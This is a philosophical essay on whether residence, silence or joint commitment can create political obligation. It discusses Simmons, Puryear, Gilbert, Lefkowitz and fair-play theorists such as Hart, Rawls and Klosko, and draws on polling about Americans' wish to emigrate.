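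People can consent by saying nothing. At the end of a company's board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks, "Any objections?", and nobody speaks. If the members were awake and heard him, they have consented. Jones now has a right to move the meeting, and they are obliged to attend on Tuesday. Their consent is tacit only because they gave it by silence, and it binds them as firmly as spoken consent would.

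Silence often means nothing, so Simmons lists five conditions that must normally hold before others may take it as consent:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the silent person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and she knows how to object.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

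A member who thought she had until Monday to object might say nothing at the meeting without agreeing to anything. Even members who understand the question do not consent by keeping quiet if objecting is too difficult or its consequences are too severe. Jones might ask anyone who objects to show it by "lopping off his arm at the elbow" or by turning a perfect back handspring. He might also be the local magistrate, and always dismiss and jail objectors. But a member who is merely nervous of Jones, or afraid of losing her lift to the station, does consent by keeping quiet. Simmons admits that he cannot draw an exact line between these cases.

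One could say instead that members who keep quiet to avoid losing an arm do consent, but that consent under threat does not bind them. Simmons thinks ordinary language allows either description. The choice makes no difference to political obligation, since the members owe Jones nothing either way.

Simmons thinks that consent to an unjust institution can still be voluntary. Rawls had argued that consent to clearly unjust institutions does not bind, because such institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. Simmons replies that extortion voids a promise because it forces a person to make it, and an institution can be unjust to other people without forcing her to consent. A promise to a scoundrel can bind, unless it is a promise to help with his crimes. So a person could bind herself even to an unjust government, though her duty to fight injustice might outweigh the obligation.

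### Acts that only imply consent

Locke thought that using a road was enough to give consent. Simmons agrees that almost any act can express consent if a convention gives it that meaning. At an auction, for example, a raised hand commits the bidder to pay. Simmons calls an act a sign of consent if, in its setting, it counts as expressing an intention to consent. He thinks Locke and many later writers confused such acts with acts that only "imply" consent. An act can imply consent in three ways.

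An act may show that someone would have consented if anyone had asked her. It may also make it senseless for her to refuse later. A man who lectures at length on what an idiot anyone would be not to consent to the government has not yet consented himself, but he would look foolish if he refused when his turn came. Finally, fairness or gratitude may bind someone as if she had consented, as with the baseball player in Simmons's answer to Locke. Such an obligation does not support a theory that bases political obligation on consent.

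The shopkeeper's tax payment does not imply consent in either of the first two ways. She would pay whether or not she would have agreed if asked, and paying is sensible even for someone who intends to refuse consent if she ever gets the chance. Whether fairness obliges her to pay is a separate question.

Simmons also distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that if Smith wins an election, it would be odd to deny that the people who voted for him consent to his holding office. That denial would be odd if "consent" meant approval, but approving of someone does not give him any rights. For example, a woman may think highly of her neighbour without having given him the right to use her car.

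The distinction also defeats a popular argument against Locke. Critics have said that residence cannot be consent because spies, gangsters and revolutionaries are residents too, and it seems ludicrous to say that they consent to a government they oppose. Simmons replies that their hostility to the government shows only that they do not approve of it. A gangster could have consented insincerely, just as people make promises they do not mean to keep.

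Writers who cannot find an act of consent have often qualified the word "consent" with an adjective instead. Simmons quotes Jeremy Bentham's mockery of "virtual consent", in which the ruler of Morocco congratulates his people on obeying only laws that have their virtual consent. The ruler's reasoning is that he makes all the laws as their virtual representative.

### The shopkeeper's silence

When the shopkeeper pays her tax without protest, she is silent in much the same way as the board members, so we can apply the five conditions to her.

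To meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, a taxpayer must first know that the situation calls for her consent. But a tax bill is a demand for money, and the officials who send it assume that the government already has a right to tax her. Her neighbours expect her to pay, but that is not asking for her permission. This condition fails in nearly every case of compliance based on mutual expectation, because people can learn what to expect of one another without anyone asking for their consent.

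There must also be a definite period for objecting. The shopkeeper may have a month to appeal against her bill, but she can only dispute the amount. Elections come at fixed times, but they let her choose who governs, not whether anyone does. Since she has no period for refusing consent, she cannot know when it ends. Her habit of paying grew over many years, and she never had a deadline for refusing.

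Whether objecting is reasonably easy depends partly on the country. In a free country, the shopkeeper can write to a newspaper, which is much easier than a back handspring. Havel's greengrocer could not do so safely. But nobody treats such a letter as a refusal of consent, and the shopkeeper would get the same bill the next spring. Refusing to pay or leaving the country might count as a refusal, but neither is easy.

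Lastly, objecting must not be extremely harmful to the objector. Compliance based on mutual expectation can meet this condition, because someone who alone departs from an equilibrium may lose as little as a lift to the station. The condition clearly fails for the usurper's guards, who expect to die if they refuse to salute. The shopkeeper's case is less clear. She risks paying 3,000 instead of 1,000, which would hurt but might not ruin her.

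Mutual expectation can keep silence from counting as consent, even when someone has asked for consent. Suppose Jones can dismiss and ruin any board member who objects alone, but would lose his own post if most of the board objected. All twelve members want to keep the Thursday meeting, but each stays silent because she expects the others to. Jones asked a clear question and gave them time to answer, and speaking would have taken no effort. Still, nobody has consented, because each member had good reason to think she would lose her livelihood if she objected.

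Dietrich's proposal that states formally ask their citizens for consent would remove some of these obstacles, if the state allowed time for replies and punished nobody for refusing. If those who refuse still have to pay taxes, the government is not relying on consent. If they do not have to pay, the shopkeeper has a good reason to refuse even if she values what the taxes buy, since she would like to be the only one not paying.

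### If staying were a formal choice

In an older proposal, from Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens reminding him that any Athenian who reaches manhood and sees how the city works may leave with all his property if he dislikes it. They say that a man who stays has undertaken to obey. Simmons finds this much more plausible than Locke's view, because Athens offers its citizens a definite choice. The political philosopher Joseph Tussman held that such a choice could make residence a sign of consent even today. He argued that staying is not involuntary just because emigration may be unpleasant.

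Simmons accepts that a state could announce such a choice and set a deadline. It could also help poor people to emigrate, which would partly answer Hume's ship objection. But emigrants cannot take their home, family and friends with them, and these are what most people value most. He suggests that emigration may be a "disaster" for most of us, "if only a small one". If so, residence might not be a sign of consent even when the state offers a formal choice.

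A small disaster is not obviously extremely harmful. Losing one's home and friends is much worse than losing a lift to the station, but many people would choose it over losing an arm. Simmons states his conclusion tentatively and leaves it to consent theorists to show how a government could obtain real consent from its residents. In any case, existing states do not offer their citizens the choice that Socrates described.

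### Philosophical anarchism

Simmons also rejects the arguments from fair play, gratitude and a duty of justice, and concludes that most citizens have no political obligations. A few, such as naturalised citizens, are exceptions because they have actually consented. Since he also holds that governments do not normally have a right to their citizens' obedience, he is a philosophical anarchist.

Simmons illustrates the position with a passage by the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. On holiday in Britain, Wolff obeys British law out of self-interest and because he sees the moral value of order. When he returns to the United States, he feels a special obligation to obey American law because his own government made it. The philosophical anarchist calls this feeling mere sentiment. Simmons agrees, and thinks that people have the same kinds of reasons to obey the law at home as abroad.

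Some philosophers find this conclusion absurd because they think it would let people break the law whenever they liked. Simmons replies that people would still have strong reasons to obey many laws. Murder, assault, theft and fraud are wrong whatever the law says. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it may kill someone where everyone else drives on the right. People also have a duty to support just governments, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice, though they owe this to any just government, not especially to their own.

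Simmons gives mutual expectation a modest role. People living under a system of law expect others to behave in certain ways and plan accordingly. If disobedience would upset those plans, that is a reason to obey, but it may not be decisive, and Simmons does not think it has to amount to a duty.

The strength of this reason depends on what people have planned. Other drivers stake their lives on a driver keeping right, so she has a very strong reason to do it. Hardly anyone's plans depend on whether the shopkeeper pays her 1,000, so her reason is weak. The usurper also plans on his guards obeying, but a guard who hates him has little reason to protect those plans.

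Philosophical anarchism still makes a practical difference. Simmons rejects the rule that people should obey the authorities unless they have a special reason not to, and thinks obedience needs as much justification as disobedience. He tells a story, probably apocryphal, about Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail for refusing to pay a tax. When his friend Ralph Waldo Emerson asked why he was there, Thoreau asked why Emerson was not. On Simmons's view, someone who helps to enforce a cruel law cannot excuse herself by citing a general duty to obey.

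Simmons thinks that some governments are just and beneficial and deserve support, even if they have no right to command. He developed this distinction in his later work on legitimacy.

### Whether consent has to be intentional

The philosopher Harry Beran defended consent by residence in a 1977 article and a 1987 book. Like Puryear, he held that staying in a country can be an act of consent. But Beran thought existing states would have to reform before they could claim authority on this basis, whereas Puryear thinks many liberal democracies already have it.

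Puryear first denies that people must intend to consent in order to do so. On a visit to Barbados, he saw a notice at the port terminal stating that entry was "deemed valid consent to screening or inspection". He understood it and walked in, intending only to reach the streets of Bridgetown. But if officers had tried to search him, he could hardly have objected that he never intended to consent.

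Simmons had already softened his position. In 1993 he granted that a man who orders a meal without realising that he will have to pay still owes the money if he should have known. In 2010 he wrote that people who consent must intend to communicate consent, but can do so insincerely, as when a man tells the police that they may search his house while planning to turn them away at the door. Puryear replies that he did not enter the terminal to communicate anything.

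If intending something means having it as an aim, Puryear seems to be right. But Simmons insisted on intention to protect people from becoming bound unknowingly or against their will. The notice at the terminal protects travellers in the same way, because they learn from it beforehand what entering will mean. The example therefore weakens the case for requiring an intention but supports Simmons's demand for a clear choice.

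Puryear goes further and argues that people can consent by staying even if they do not intend to stay. Adapting an example by the philosopher Michael Huemer, he imagines a host who announces that anyone still at his party after ten o'clock agrees to a cleaning charge on their credit card. A guest hears this and means to leave in time, but gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host may charge him, and concludes that people who stay in a country out of inertia may likewise consent by staying.

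But the host and the authorities in Barbados may set conditions because they already have a right to keep people out. Although the examples show that people can accept terms without intending to, they do not explain how a government that gets its authority from residence could already have the right to set those terms.

### What residents should know

According to Beran, adults in countries with universal education know three facts. A person who remains in a state when she comes of age accepts full membership in it. Someone who accepts membership in an association with rules takes on an obligation to obey them, unless there was coercion, deception or the like. The state is an association with rules. It follows that she takes on an obligation to obey by remaining. Beran thought people who never draw this conclusion may be negligent, since they should consider what their new status and rights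 involve.

Simmons answered in 1993 that Beran had merely asserted that ordinary people know these things. They do not act as if they joined a political association when they came of age. He thought it "ridiculous" to call their ignorance negligent. Hume's observation that most people think they were born to obey supports him.

Puryear concedes that many people may not know that they accept membership by staying, but he argues that they should know it. Most educated adults understand that they submit to the local government's authority when they travel abroad, and that they cannot escape punishment by pleading ignorance of its laws. He thinks it is a small step from there to the conclusion that they consent to their own government by willingly staying in their own country, and that anyone who accepts the first claim but not the second is irrational.

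This step seems larger than Puryear suggests. A tourist knows that the police will arrest her if she steals, and she may think they have the right to do so. But she need not think she gave them this right by crossing the border. She would expect them to arrest a local thief too, although he was born there and never crossed a border. She would also expect to be arrested in a country whose rulers she considered criminals. If she does not believe that entering a country is consent, it is not irrational for her to deny that staying in one is.

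The man in the restaurant has less excuse than the shopkeeper. Restaurants everywhere charge for food, and any waiter could have told him so. If the shopkeeper asked at her town hall by what date she had to emigrate to withhold her consent, the clerk would not understand the question. It also seems harsh to blame her for missing something that, by Puryear's own account, almost all political philosophers reject.

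### Staying because one wants to

Hume and Simmons both argued that most people are not free to leave. Puryear replies that people can do something freely even when they could not have done otherwise. He uses an example from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man cannot leave, but he stays willingly because he is glad to be there. If he came to want to leave, his staying would no longer be voluntary. Puryear concludes that people stay voluntarily if and only if they want to stay.

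Simmons had accepted part of this in 2010. He agreed that a woman may freely choose to spend the evening at home even if someone has secretly blocked her doors. He objected to consent that people give only because they have no other option, especially when someone has removed their options to get it. He added that a state which makes people choose between consent and emigration exploits their vulnerability. He had also pointed out that everyone has to live in some state, and that all states make much the same basic demands.

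Puryear thinks this objection applies to few people in liberal democracies. He suspects that most Americans would stay even if they could move to a "libertarian paradise", because they are attached to the people, places or culture around them, or to the life they are used to. He contrasts them with the philosopher Michael Otsuka's example of a woman who climbs a tree only to escape a flood. Most residents find their country attractive in itself, so Puryear thinks that the lack of an alternative does not force them to stay and that the state does not exploit them.

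Locke's example shows that a person can willingly stay in a place he cannot leave, but staying willingly is different from agreeing to something. Suppose the man who locked the door shouts through it that anyone still inside at noon will owe him rent. The prisoner hears him and goes on talking happily to his friend. He stays because he wants to, but it would be strange to say that he now owes rent. Puryear says he claims only that most people willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. To get from willing residence to consent, he has to rely on his argument that people should know what staying means.

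Chairman Jones's board raises a similar problem. Suppose that one member prefers Tuesday and would have kept silent even if there were no penalty for objecting. On Puryear's test, her silence is voluntary. But Jones has threatened objectors with the loss of an arm, so he cannot tell her silence from that of her frightened colleagues and may not take it as consent. Simmons allows her to correct this by confirming that she meant to agree. In the same way, a resident could say that she accepts her government's authority, which would be much better evidence of consent than the fact that she lives there.

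People also often want to stay for the same reasons that Simmons thought made leaving disastrous. A woman who stays to be near her elderly mother wants to stay and would lose a great deal by leaving, but her wish has nothing to do with the government.

### How many people want to stay

Puryear grants that people who want to leave the United States but cannot have not consented by living there. He thinks they are a very small minority, "probably less than ten percent" of the population, but he cites no data.

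Gallup regularly asks people whether, ideally, they would move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity, or would prefer to stay. In January 2019, it reported that 16 per cent of Americans had said they would like to move when asked in 2017 and again in 2018, up from an average of 10 per cent during Barack Obama's presidency. Puryear's estimate was close to the older figure, but it already looked low in the year he published it.

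The share has since risen. According to Gallup's *Record Numbers of Younger Women Want to Leave the U.S*, about one in five Americans wanted to move abroad in 2025, including 40 per cent of women aged 15 to 44. Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 and found that 19 per cent would rather live in another country. A few weeks earlier, Elon University Poll's *America250 National Survey* (2026) asked 1,000 adults whether there was any other country they would rather live in, and 35 per cent said yes.

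These figures do not measure exactly what Puryear was estimating. Gallup warns that many people who would like to move have no intention of doing so. Some of them could leave if they tried, so lack of choice is not their only reason for staying. Others may like living in Ohio but would prefer Italy. Puryear counts people as staying voluntarily if they stay at least partly because they want to, and many of these people would qualify. But the polls may also miss some unwilling residents. A woman who would emigrate if she could take her mother might tell Gallup she would prefer to stay.

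The true share of unwilling residents could therefore still be below 10 per cent, but the polls do not support such a low estimate. The United States is not unusual among rich democracies either. Ray and Pugliese, in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, report that 21 per cent of adults in the European Union wanted to move in 2025, compared with 15 per cent worldwide.

Most Americans in all these polls would rather stay, so Puryear's theory would still apply to a majority if the rest of his argument worked. A bigger difficulty is that poorer Americans and critics of the government are more likely to want to leave. In 2017 and 2018, 30 per cent of the poorest fifth of Americans wanted to move, compared with 12 per cent of the richest fifth. In 2025, people who disapproved of the country's leadership were 25 percentage points more likely to want to move than people who approved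 of it. On Puryear's theory, a government would tend to have authority over fewer of the poor and fewer of its opponents, who are often the people who most want to know whether they have to obey.

If residence is consent only while people want to stay, a person's consent could also change with her wishes. Locke's man stops staying voluntarily as soon as he wants to leave. Similarly, the shopkeeper might consent under one president and stop consenting under the next, though she lives in the same house and pays the same tax. Consent to a lease is different, because a tenant who comes to hate her flat still owes the rent until the lease ends.

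### Wants that someone else has produced

Puryear makes an exception for people whose wants come from extreme manipulation. If the man's captor had brainwashed him into wanting to stay in the room, his staying would not be voluntary, even if he insisted that it was. The same goes for residents whose government has made them want to stay in this way.

Puryear suggests that manipulation of this kind bypasses or overrides a person's reason, so that she no longer responds properly to relevant considerations. For example, a regime might condition its subjects so thoroughly that they could not see its cruelty as a reason to flee. He does not think ordinary patriotic education has this effect. American children pledge allegiance to the flag, sing the national anthem and learn to revere the country's founding documents, but they can still weigh reasons for leaving when they grow up. He concludes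 that the exception matters for oppressive dictatorships but not for liberal democracies.

Simmons has a lower opinion of civic education. He thinks "not very subtle policies of political indoctrination" help explain why so many people believe governments have a right to obedience. The two views are compatible, since schooling could mislead people about their government's rights without taking away their ability to reason about where to live. The polls give Puryear some support on this point, because many Americans who grew up with the pledge and the anthem now say they would rather live elsewhere.

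Puryear's exception for manipulation seems too narrow, though, because a government can also mislead people who reason well. Suppose it censors all foreign news and publishes false reports of famine abroad. Its citizens compare their own country with what they have read about the others, and sensibly decide to stay. Nothing has bypassed their reason, so on Puryear's description of manipulation they stay voluntarily. He could reply that they lack the knowledge that consent requires. But he requires only that people know, or should know, that they are consenting and roughly to what, and these citizens might know both.

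Beran's version handles this case better, because he held that joining an association does not bind people who were deceived. The same rule should apply when a ruler deceives people about one another. The guards reason correctly from what they see, but the usurper has kept them from learning what their comrades want. Even a guard who had expressly agreed to serve on that basis could reasonably deny that his agreement bound him.

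## Gilbert's theory that joint commitment binds without a contract, 1989 to 2006

Simmons and Puryear disagree about what each resident does on her own when she stays in a country. Margaret Gilbert, who criticised Lewis over the rabbit hunters, is more interested in what people do together. She introduced the idea of joint commitment in *On Social Facts* (1989) and based a theory of political obligation on it in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006). Of the main writers, she comes closest to saying that mutual understanding by itself can bind people, but she does not think that expecting one another to obey is enough.

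### A lock with two keys

Gilbert starts from personal decisions. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), she imagines that Sophia decides to have lunch at Café Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When Sophia notices, she criticises herself. Gilbert thinks Sophia has made a mistake, even if she chose the café on a whim, because her decision gave her a reason to go there that lasts until she changes her mind.

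People can also commit themselves jointly. Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says yes. Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and this is common knowledge between them. On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment requires nothing more. It gives Bob and Lily each a reason to dance, and neither can cancel it alone. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) compares a personal decision to a lock whose only key belongs to the person who decided. A joint commitment is like a lock that opens only if every party turns their own key.

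Lily can still walk off the dance floor, but she would be breaking the commitment. Gilbert says that Bob has the standing to demand that she dance and to rebuke her if she doesn't. He might still be wrong to use that standing, for instance if Lily has just heard that her father is ill.

People can make a joint commitment without promising anything. Suppose Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. Gilbert thinks that in an agreement, both obligations come from one joint commitment, so if Mike breaks it, Jane's obligation ends too. If they had simply exchanged promises, Jane's promise would still bind her after Mike had broken his.

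Every agreement is a joint commitment, but people can also commit jointly without agreeing to anything. Thomas Smith (2007), in a review of *A Theory of Political Obligation*, explains that a meaningful look, or silence when someone else says "we", can express readiness to commit. His own example is a person who says nothing when their spouse announces aggressively, "We're leaving." People may express their readiness at different times over a long period, without deliberating or having much choice.

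Joint commitment is not consent in the sense used here, because it need not be voluntary. Smith adds that in a traditional social contract, each person creates her own obligation to the others by something she does, whereas in Gilbert's theory all the members together create the obligation that each has to the others. Smith describes the members as taking a right over each person's conduct, which under a contract each person would give them.

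### Tea at four o'clock

Lewis explains conventions by people's expectations and preferences. Gilbert objects that this leaves out what people owe one another. Guala quotes her example of a community where people regularly take tea at four. Everyone knows this, but nobody thinks it is mandatory. When Sally invites Charles to tea at five, he may be a little surprised, but he sees nothing improper in it. Gilbert says we would not call tea at four a convention there. Guala replies that people use the word "convention" too loosely for the example to settle anything.

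He seems to be right about the word, but Gilbert's distinction does not depend on it. In *Social Convention Revisited* (2008), she says that the two accounts are compatible and that anyone who wants to understand social order should consider both. If Charles wants company and expects to find it at four, he has a reason to come then. If he comes at five, he misses the company but owes nobody an apology. If the community were jointly committed to tea at four, the others could rebuke him for coming late.

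Gilbert doubts that, without a joint commitment, people gain the standing to demand something merely because they expect or rely on it. She imagines that she has regularly given food to a homeless person near her house. She has never promised or even decided to continue, but the person now relies on her. She allows that she may have a moral duty to go on. If Gilbert is right about standing, the shopkeeper does not owe her neighbours her tax merely because they expect her to pay it.

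### Commitment among millions of strangers

Gilbert holds that a political society consists of people who are jointly committed to accepting certain rules about who decides matters for them. They might be committed to doing whatever a particular person commands, or to obeying whoever holds an office under a constitution. Bob and Lily can see and hear each other, but most citizens of a modern state will never meet. According to David Lefkowitz's 2007 review of *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Gilbert thinks that strangers can be jointly committed if four conditions hold:

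1. They share an idea of the population, such as "people living on the island" or "Americans".
2. Each is ready to be jointly committed with all the others.
3. Each has expressed this readiness to the others as islanders, or as Americans.
4. Their readiness is common knowledge in the population.

The shopkeeper would need to know that people in her country are generally ready to uphold its institutions together, and that they know the same about her, but she would not need to know the name of anyone in the next town.

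Gilbert leaves it to empirical study whether any real population meets these conditions. Her philosophical claim is that the members of a political society are obliged to uphold its institutions, because being a member just is being party to such a commitment. This claim does not identify the members. Smith compares a mere resident to a swallowed coin, which is inside the body but, unlike the liver, not part of it. Whether the shopkeeper is more like the coin or the liver depends on what she and her compatriots have expressed and what they know about one another, which we cannot learn by analysing the idea of membership.

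As evidence of joint commitment, Gilbert notes that people commonly talk about "our" country and "our" laws, and that others don't object. But the libertarian writer Aaron Ross Powell points out in an essay that people usually learn from birth to identify with their country, so it is hardly surprising that they talk this way. They can do so and still consistently deny that they have political obligations. People also complain about "our" weather without having made any commitment. Such talk is better evidence when people use it to make demands, as when someone tells a tax evader that these are our schools and he has to help pay for them.

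### The robber and the promise

Gilbert claims that a joint commitment obligates people even when someone has forced them into it. In an example from her 2006 book, Jack comes upon Carol robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert accepts that Jack has no moral duty to keep quiet, and that Carol would not be morally justified in rebuking him if he called. Yet Gilbert thinks he has an obligation of some kind, because Carol could rebuke him by citing his promise.

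To explain how an obligation can survive when no moral duty does, Gilbert describes Sally, who sees a child fall and break its arm. Sally has a duty to help at once. A minute later an elderly person collapses nearby with a heart attack, and Sally has to go there first. Gilbert says that Sally's duty to help the child immediately has disappeared, because this kind of duty depends on the whole situation. By contrast, someone who agrees to attend a party but misses it to save a life does the right thing and still breaks the agreement. In the same way, Carol's gun may remove any moral duty Jack would have had without removing the obligation that comes from his promise.

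If this is correct, it undermines Simmons's argument that people whose only alternative is emigration can hardly consent. Gilbert answers that people can make agreements that obligate them even under outright coercion. She says captives who pledge allegiance to a conqueror to save their lives have a reason to keep the pledge.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this separates political obligation entirely from justice. The subjects of a cruel regime could be obliged to uphold it, though morality might require them to break that obligation. Gilbert's theory therefore does not show that a government has a moral right to rule, or that its subjects have a political obligation in the usual sense, which is a moral duty. She replies that an obligation is political because of what it requires, such as obeying the law, not because it is moral. But a philosophical anarchist could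 accept that the shopkeeper has an obligation of this kind and still deny that evading her tax is morally wrong.

### Lefkowitz's objection

Lefkowitz adds another robber, Fran, who also robbed Jack but did not make him promise anything. It would be bizarre for her to rebuke him for calling the police, whereas Carol's rebuke would at least make sense. Lefkowitz agrees that the promise explains this difference, but denies that it gives Jack any reason to keep quiet.

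His denial matters because Gilbert holds that a genuine obligation must give a person a reason that outweighs her inclinations and self-interest. On her definition, Jack would be acting irrationally if he called the police simply because he wanted his property back. Lefkowitz thinks this would not be irrational. He compares joint commitments to legal obligations, which can exist without giving anyone a reason to act. Marmor (1996), in *On convention*, had already complained that Gilbert's theory does not explain why conventions give people reasons.

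Lefkowitz raises a similar problem about immoral promises. In one example, Alice takes Belle's money and promises to kill Cass, but does not do it. Gilbert says that Belle has paid for Alice's future action and in a sense owns it, so Alice owes her compensation. Lefkowitz answers that Belle never had a right to Cass's death, so nobody can owe her compensation for withholding it.

Gilbert's best reply draws on her account of personal decisions. Sophia has a reason to go to Café Rosso because she decided to, whether or not the café is any good. If Jack had decided alone, out of fear, not to call the police, he too would have had a reason to keep quiet until he changed his mind. It seems arbitrary to say that a decision made in fear can give him a reason when he makes it alone but not when he makes it with Carol.

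Lefkowitz also suspects that moral reasons would always override a coerced or immoral commitment, which would make it a strange sort of reason. Gilbert can answer with her example of Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. After a very enjoyable evening with Emily, Ben finds that he would like to marry her. He is indecisive, so the agreement may be what finally moves him, and nothing in the story makes it wrong for him to keep it.

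However, the comparison with personal decisions helps Gilbert less than it seems to. Sophia's decision requires only that she either go to the café or change her mind. Once Jack has changed his mind, he can call the police without inconsistency, so Gilbert has to explain why he also needs Carol's agreement. In her 1993 article she says that someone who breaks a joint commitment ignores "another's legitimate interest in the matter". This is plausible for Lily, whom Bob would let down if he left the dance floor because he was bored. But Carol acquired her interest in Jack's silence by pointing a gun at him, and it is hard to see how that interest could be legitimate.

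Lefkowitz's objection therefore seems to succeed against coerced commitments, though not free ones. He suggests that a joint commitment creates a genuine obligation only if nobody has forced the parties into it and it does not conflict with morality. These restrictions make Gilbert's theory much more plausible, but it no longer avoids Simmons's question of whether people have a real choice about which state they live in.

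### Readiness or prudence

Even a free joint commitment requires people to express readiness, and most compliance does not clearly express anything. Gilbert acknowledges that people may obey a regime wholly from fear, or partly because they feel party to something like an agreement. The two kinds of obedience may look the same from the outside.

The shopkeeper would stop paying if most of her street stopped without being punished, but we could not infer from this whether she had been paying from prudence or joint commitment. A prudent shopkeeper would stop because she no longer feared a fine, while a jointly committed one might stop because others had broken the commitment, which Gilbert thinks can free everyone from it.

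We would learn more from what she does when the others keep paying. Suppose the tax office loses her file, so she can safely skip a year. A merely prudent taxpayer would keep the money and think it nobody else's business. A committed one might keep it too, but she would think her neighbours were entitled to an explanation. We could also ask what she says about a neighbour who evades his tax. She might call him lucky or foolish, or she might tell him he owes it to the rest of them. Even this last answer would not be conclusive, because she might just think he was being unfair.

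The clearest sign would be whether she thinks she needs the others' agreement to leave the arrangement, as she should if she is jointly committed. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, tested whether people believe this about a much simpler joint activity. They gave 214 American adults one of four stories about two people walking, one of whom suddenly turns off. One story contained no signs that the two were walking together, one contained weak signs, and one contained strong signs. In the fourth, they had exchanged promises. Participants rated how far the two were acting together, and whether the person leaving had to ask permission, on scales from 0 ("not at all") to 6.

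| | Acting together (median) | Must ask permission (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of walking together | 1 | 0 |
| Weak signs | 2.5 | 0 |
| Strong signs | 4 | 1 |
| Exchange of promises | 4 | 3 |

When there were strong signs, participants thought the two were acting together as much as when they had promised, yet few saw much need to ask permission. The difference in permission ratings between these two stories did not quite reach statistical significance, so the experiment does not firmly establish that promising is what matters. But the permission ratings for strong signs were also not significantly higher than those for people who merely happened to be walking near each other. This is awkward for Gilbert, because she claims to describe how people ordinarily understand acting together, and in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) she still held that each party needs the others'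 agreement to leave early.

Earlier experiments by the same researchers suggested that people do think someone should tell the others before leaving. If people thought the same about their country, the shopkeeper could end her obligation by writing to the town hall. But people may well take a country more seriously than a walk, and researchers would have to ask them to find out.

Outward signs of readiness can also mislead. Each of the usurper's hundred guards salutes with the rest, so each seems ready to join the others in serving the usurper. But none of them is, and readiness that does not exist cannot be common knowledge, so by the four conditions they are not jointly committed. Gilbert does doubt that people can escape a commitment by only pretending to be willing. If a convincing pretence were enough to create a commitment, the guards would be bound to serve a man they all want gone.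 They could release themselves only by agreement, and the usurper has made sure that they cannot discuss it.

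## Theories of legitimacy that do not require consent, since 1955

The usurper's guards owe him nothing, because they never agreed to serve him and gain nothing by it. Most subjects of a decent government never agreed to serve it either, but since the 1950s philosophers have tried to derive a right to rule from three other facts: the subjects benefit from the government, it could not protect them unless they generally obeyed, and many of them think well of it.

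### Fair play

In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a kind of obligation that needs no promise. Hart thought that when several people carry on a joint enterprise by following rules that restrict what each may do, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs. Those who have benefited owe this restraint to the other participants, even if the rules let officials enforce it.

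Rawls stated the conditions more fully in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). The scheme must be just, and it must provide benefits to everyone in it that depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Cooperating must require some sacrifice, and a person must be able to get the benefits without making that sacrifice. A person who accepts the benefits then has to do her part.

The shopkeeper's tax fits these conditions fairly well if her state is just. Fair play also gives her a reason to pay when she could safely evade the tax, which Hume's argument from public interest did not. Suppose 10,000 people each owe 1,000 for the town's police and street lights. If she evades and the others make up the difference, each of them pays about 0.10 more. This hardly harms anyone, but she still takes advantage of people who bear a burden she has avoided.

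On this account, she owes her share because the others actually pay theirs. If they were all secretly evading and the town was paying its police with borrowed money, she would owe them nothing, however confidently she expected them to pay. Mutual expectation helps keep the scheme going but does not create her obligation to pay.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a public address system and assign everyone, including you, one day a year to run it. Each person plays records, reads the news and tells funny stories. After 138 days your turn comes. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day. If you did, he says, people could throw books into your house and then demand payment.

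Rawls had written about accepting benefits, though, and you only received the broadcasts. Simmons illustrated the difference in 1979 with Jones, who votes against digging a village well, refuses to contribute, and then takes water from it. Jones owes his share because he has accepted a benefit, although he has not consented. But nobody can avoid the benefits of an army or a police force without moving away. Simmons thinks a person accepts benefits like these only if she takes them willingly, knows that they come from other people's cooperation, and thinks they are worth the burdens of contributing. Many citizens hardly notice these benefits, or think they buy them from the government with their taxes. He concludes that fair play binds very few people to their states.

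The political theorist George Klosko replied in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that some goods, such as national defence and law and order, are necessary to any acceptable life, so we may presume that everyone wants them. On his view, someone who merely receives such a good owes her share of the burden of providing it, as long as the good is worth that burden and the scheme divides its burdens fairly. Nozick's example of funny stories over a loudspeaker is not an objection to this version, because nobody needs them.

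In Mack's example, Cici stops a robbery and then bills the victim, Bea. Bea owes her nothing, even though safety from robbers is about as necessary as a good can be. This seems compatible with Klosko's view, because Cici acted alone. If Bea's neighbours took turns to stand watch through the winter, and Bea slept safely every night but refused to take a turn, her refusal would look much worse, because the neighbours would all be giving something up under a common rule. Klosko seems right about the night watch, and probably about the part of the shopkeeper's tax that pays for police, but it is harder to say this about the part that pays for the town's museum.

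Even if Bea owes her neighbours one cold night, it does not follow that they may appoint a captain whose orders she must obey. Simmons (1999) makes a similar point about individuals in *Justification and Legitimacy*. We do not usually think that someone who gives other people benefits they never asked for gains a right to direct or coerce them. A defender of fair play could answer that in a scheme with millions of members, somebody has to decide each person's share. This may be true, but it is a different argument for authority, based on the need for a common decision.

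### Why being obeyed might matter

Suppose a town is running out of water. It could ration by street or by house number. Either plan would work if everyone followed it, but the reservoir will run dry if half the town follows each. The council chooses streets. A resident who preferred house numbers does no good by following that plan alone. The council can solve the problem only because people expect one another to do what it decides.

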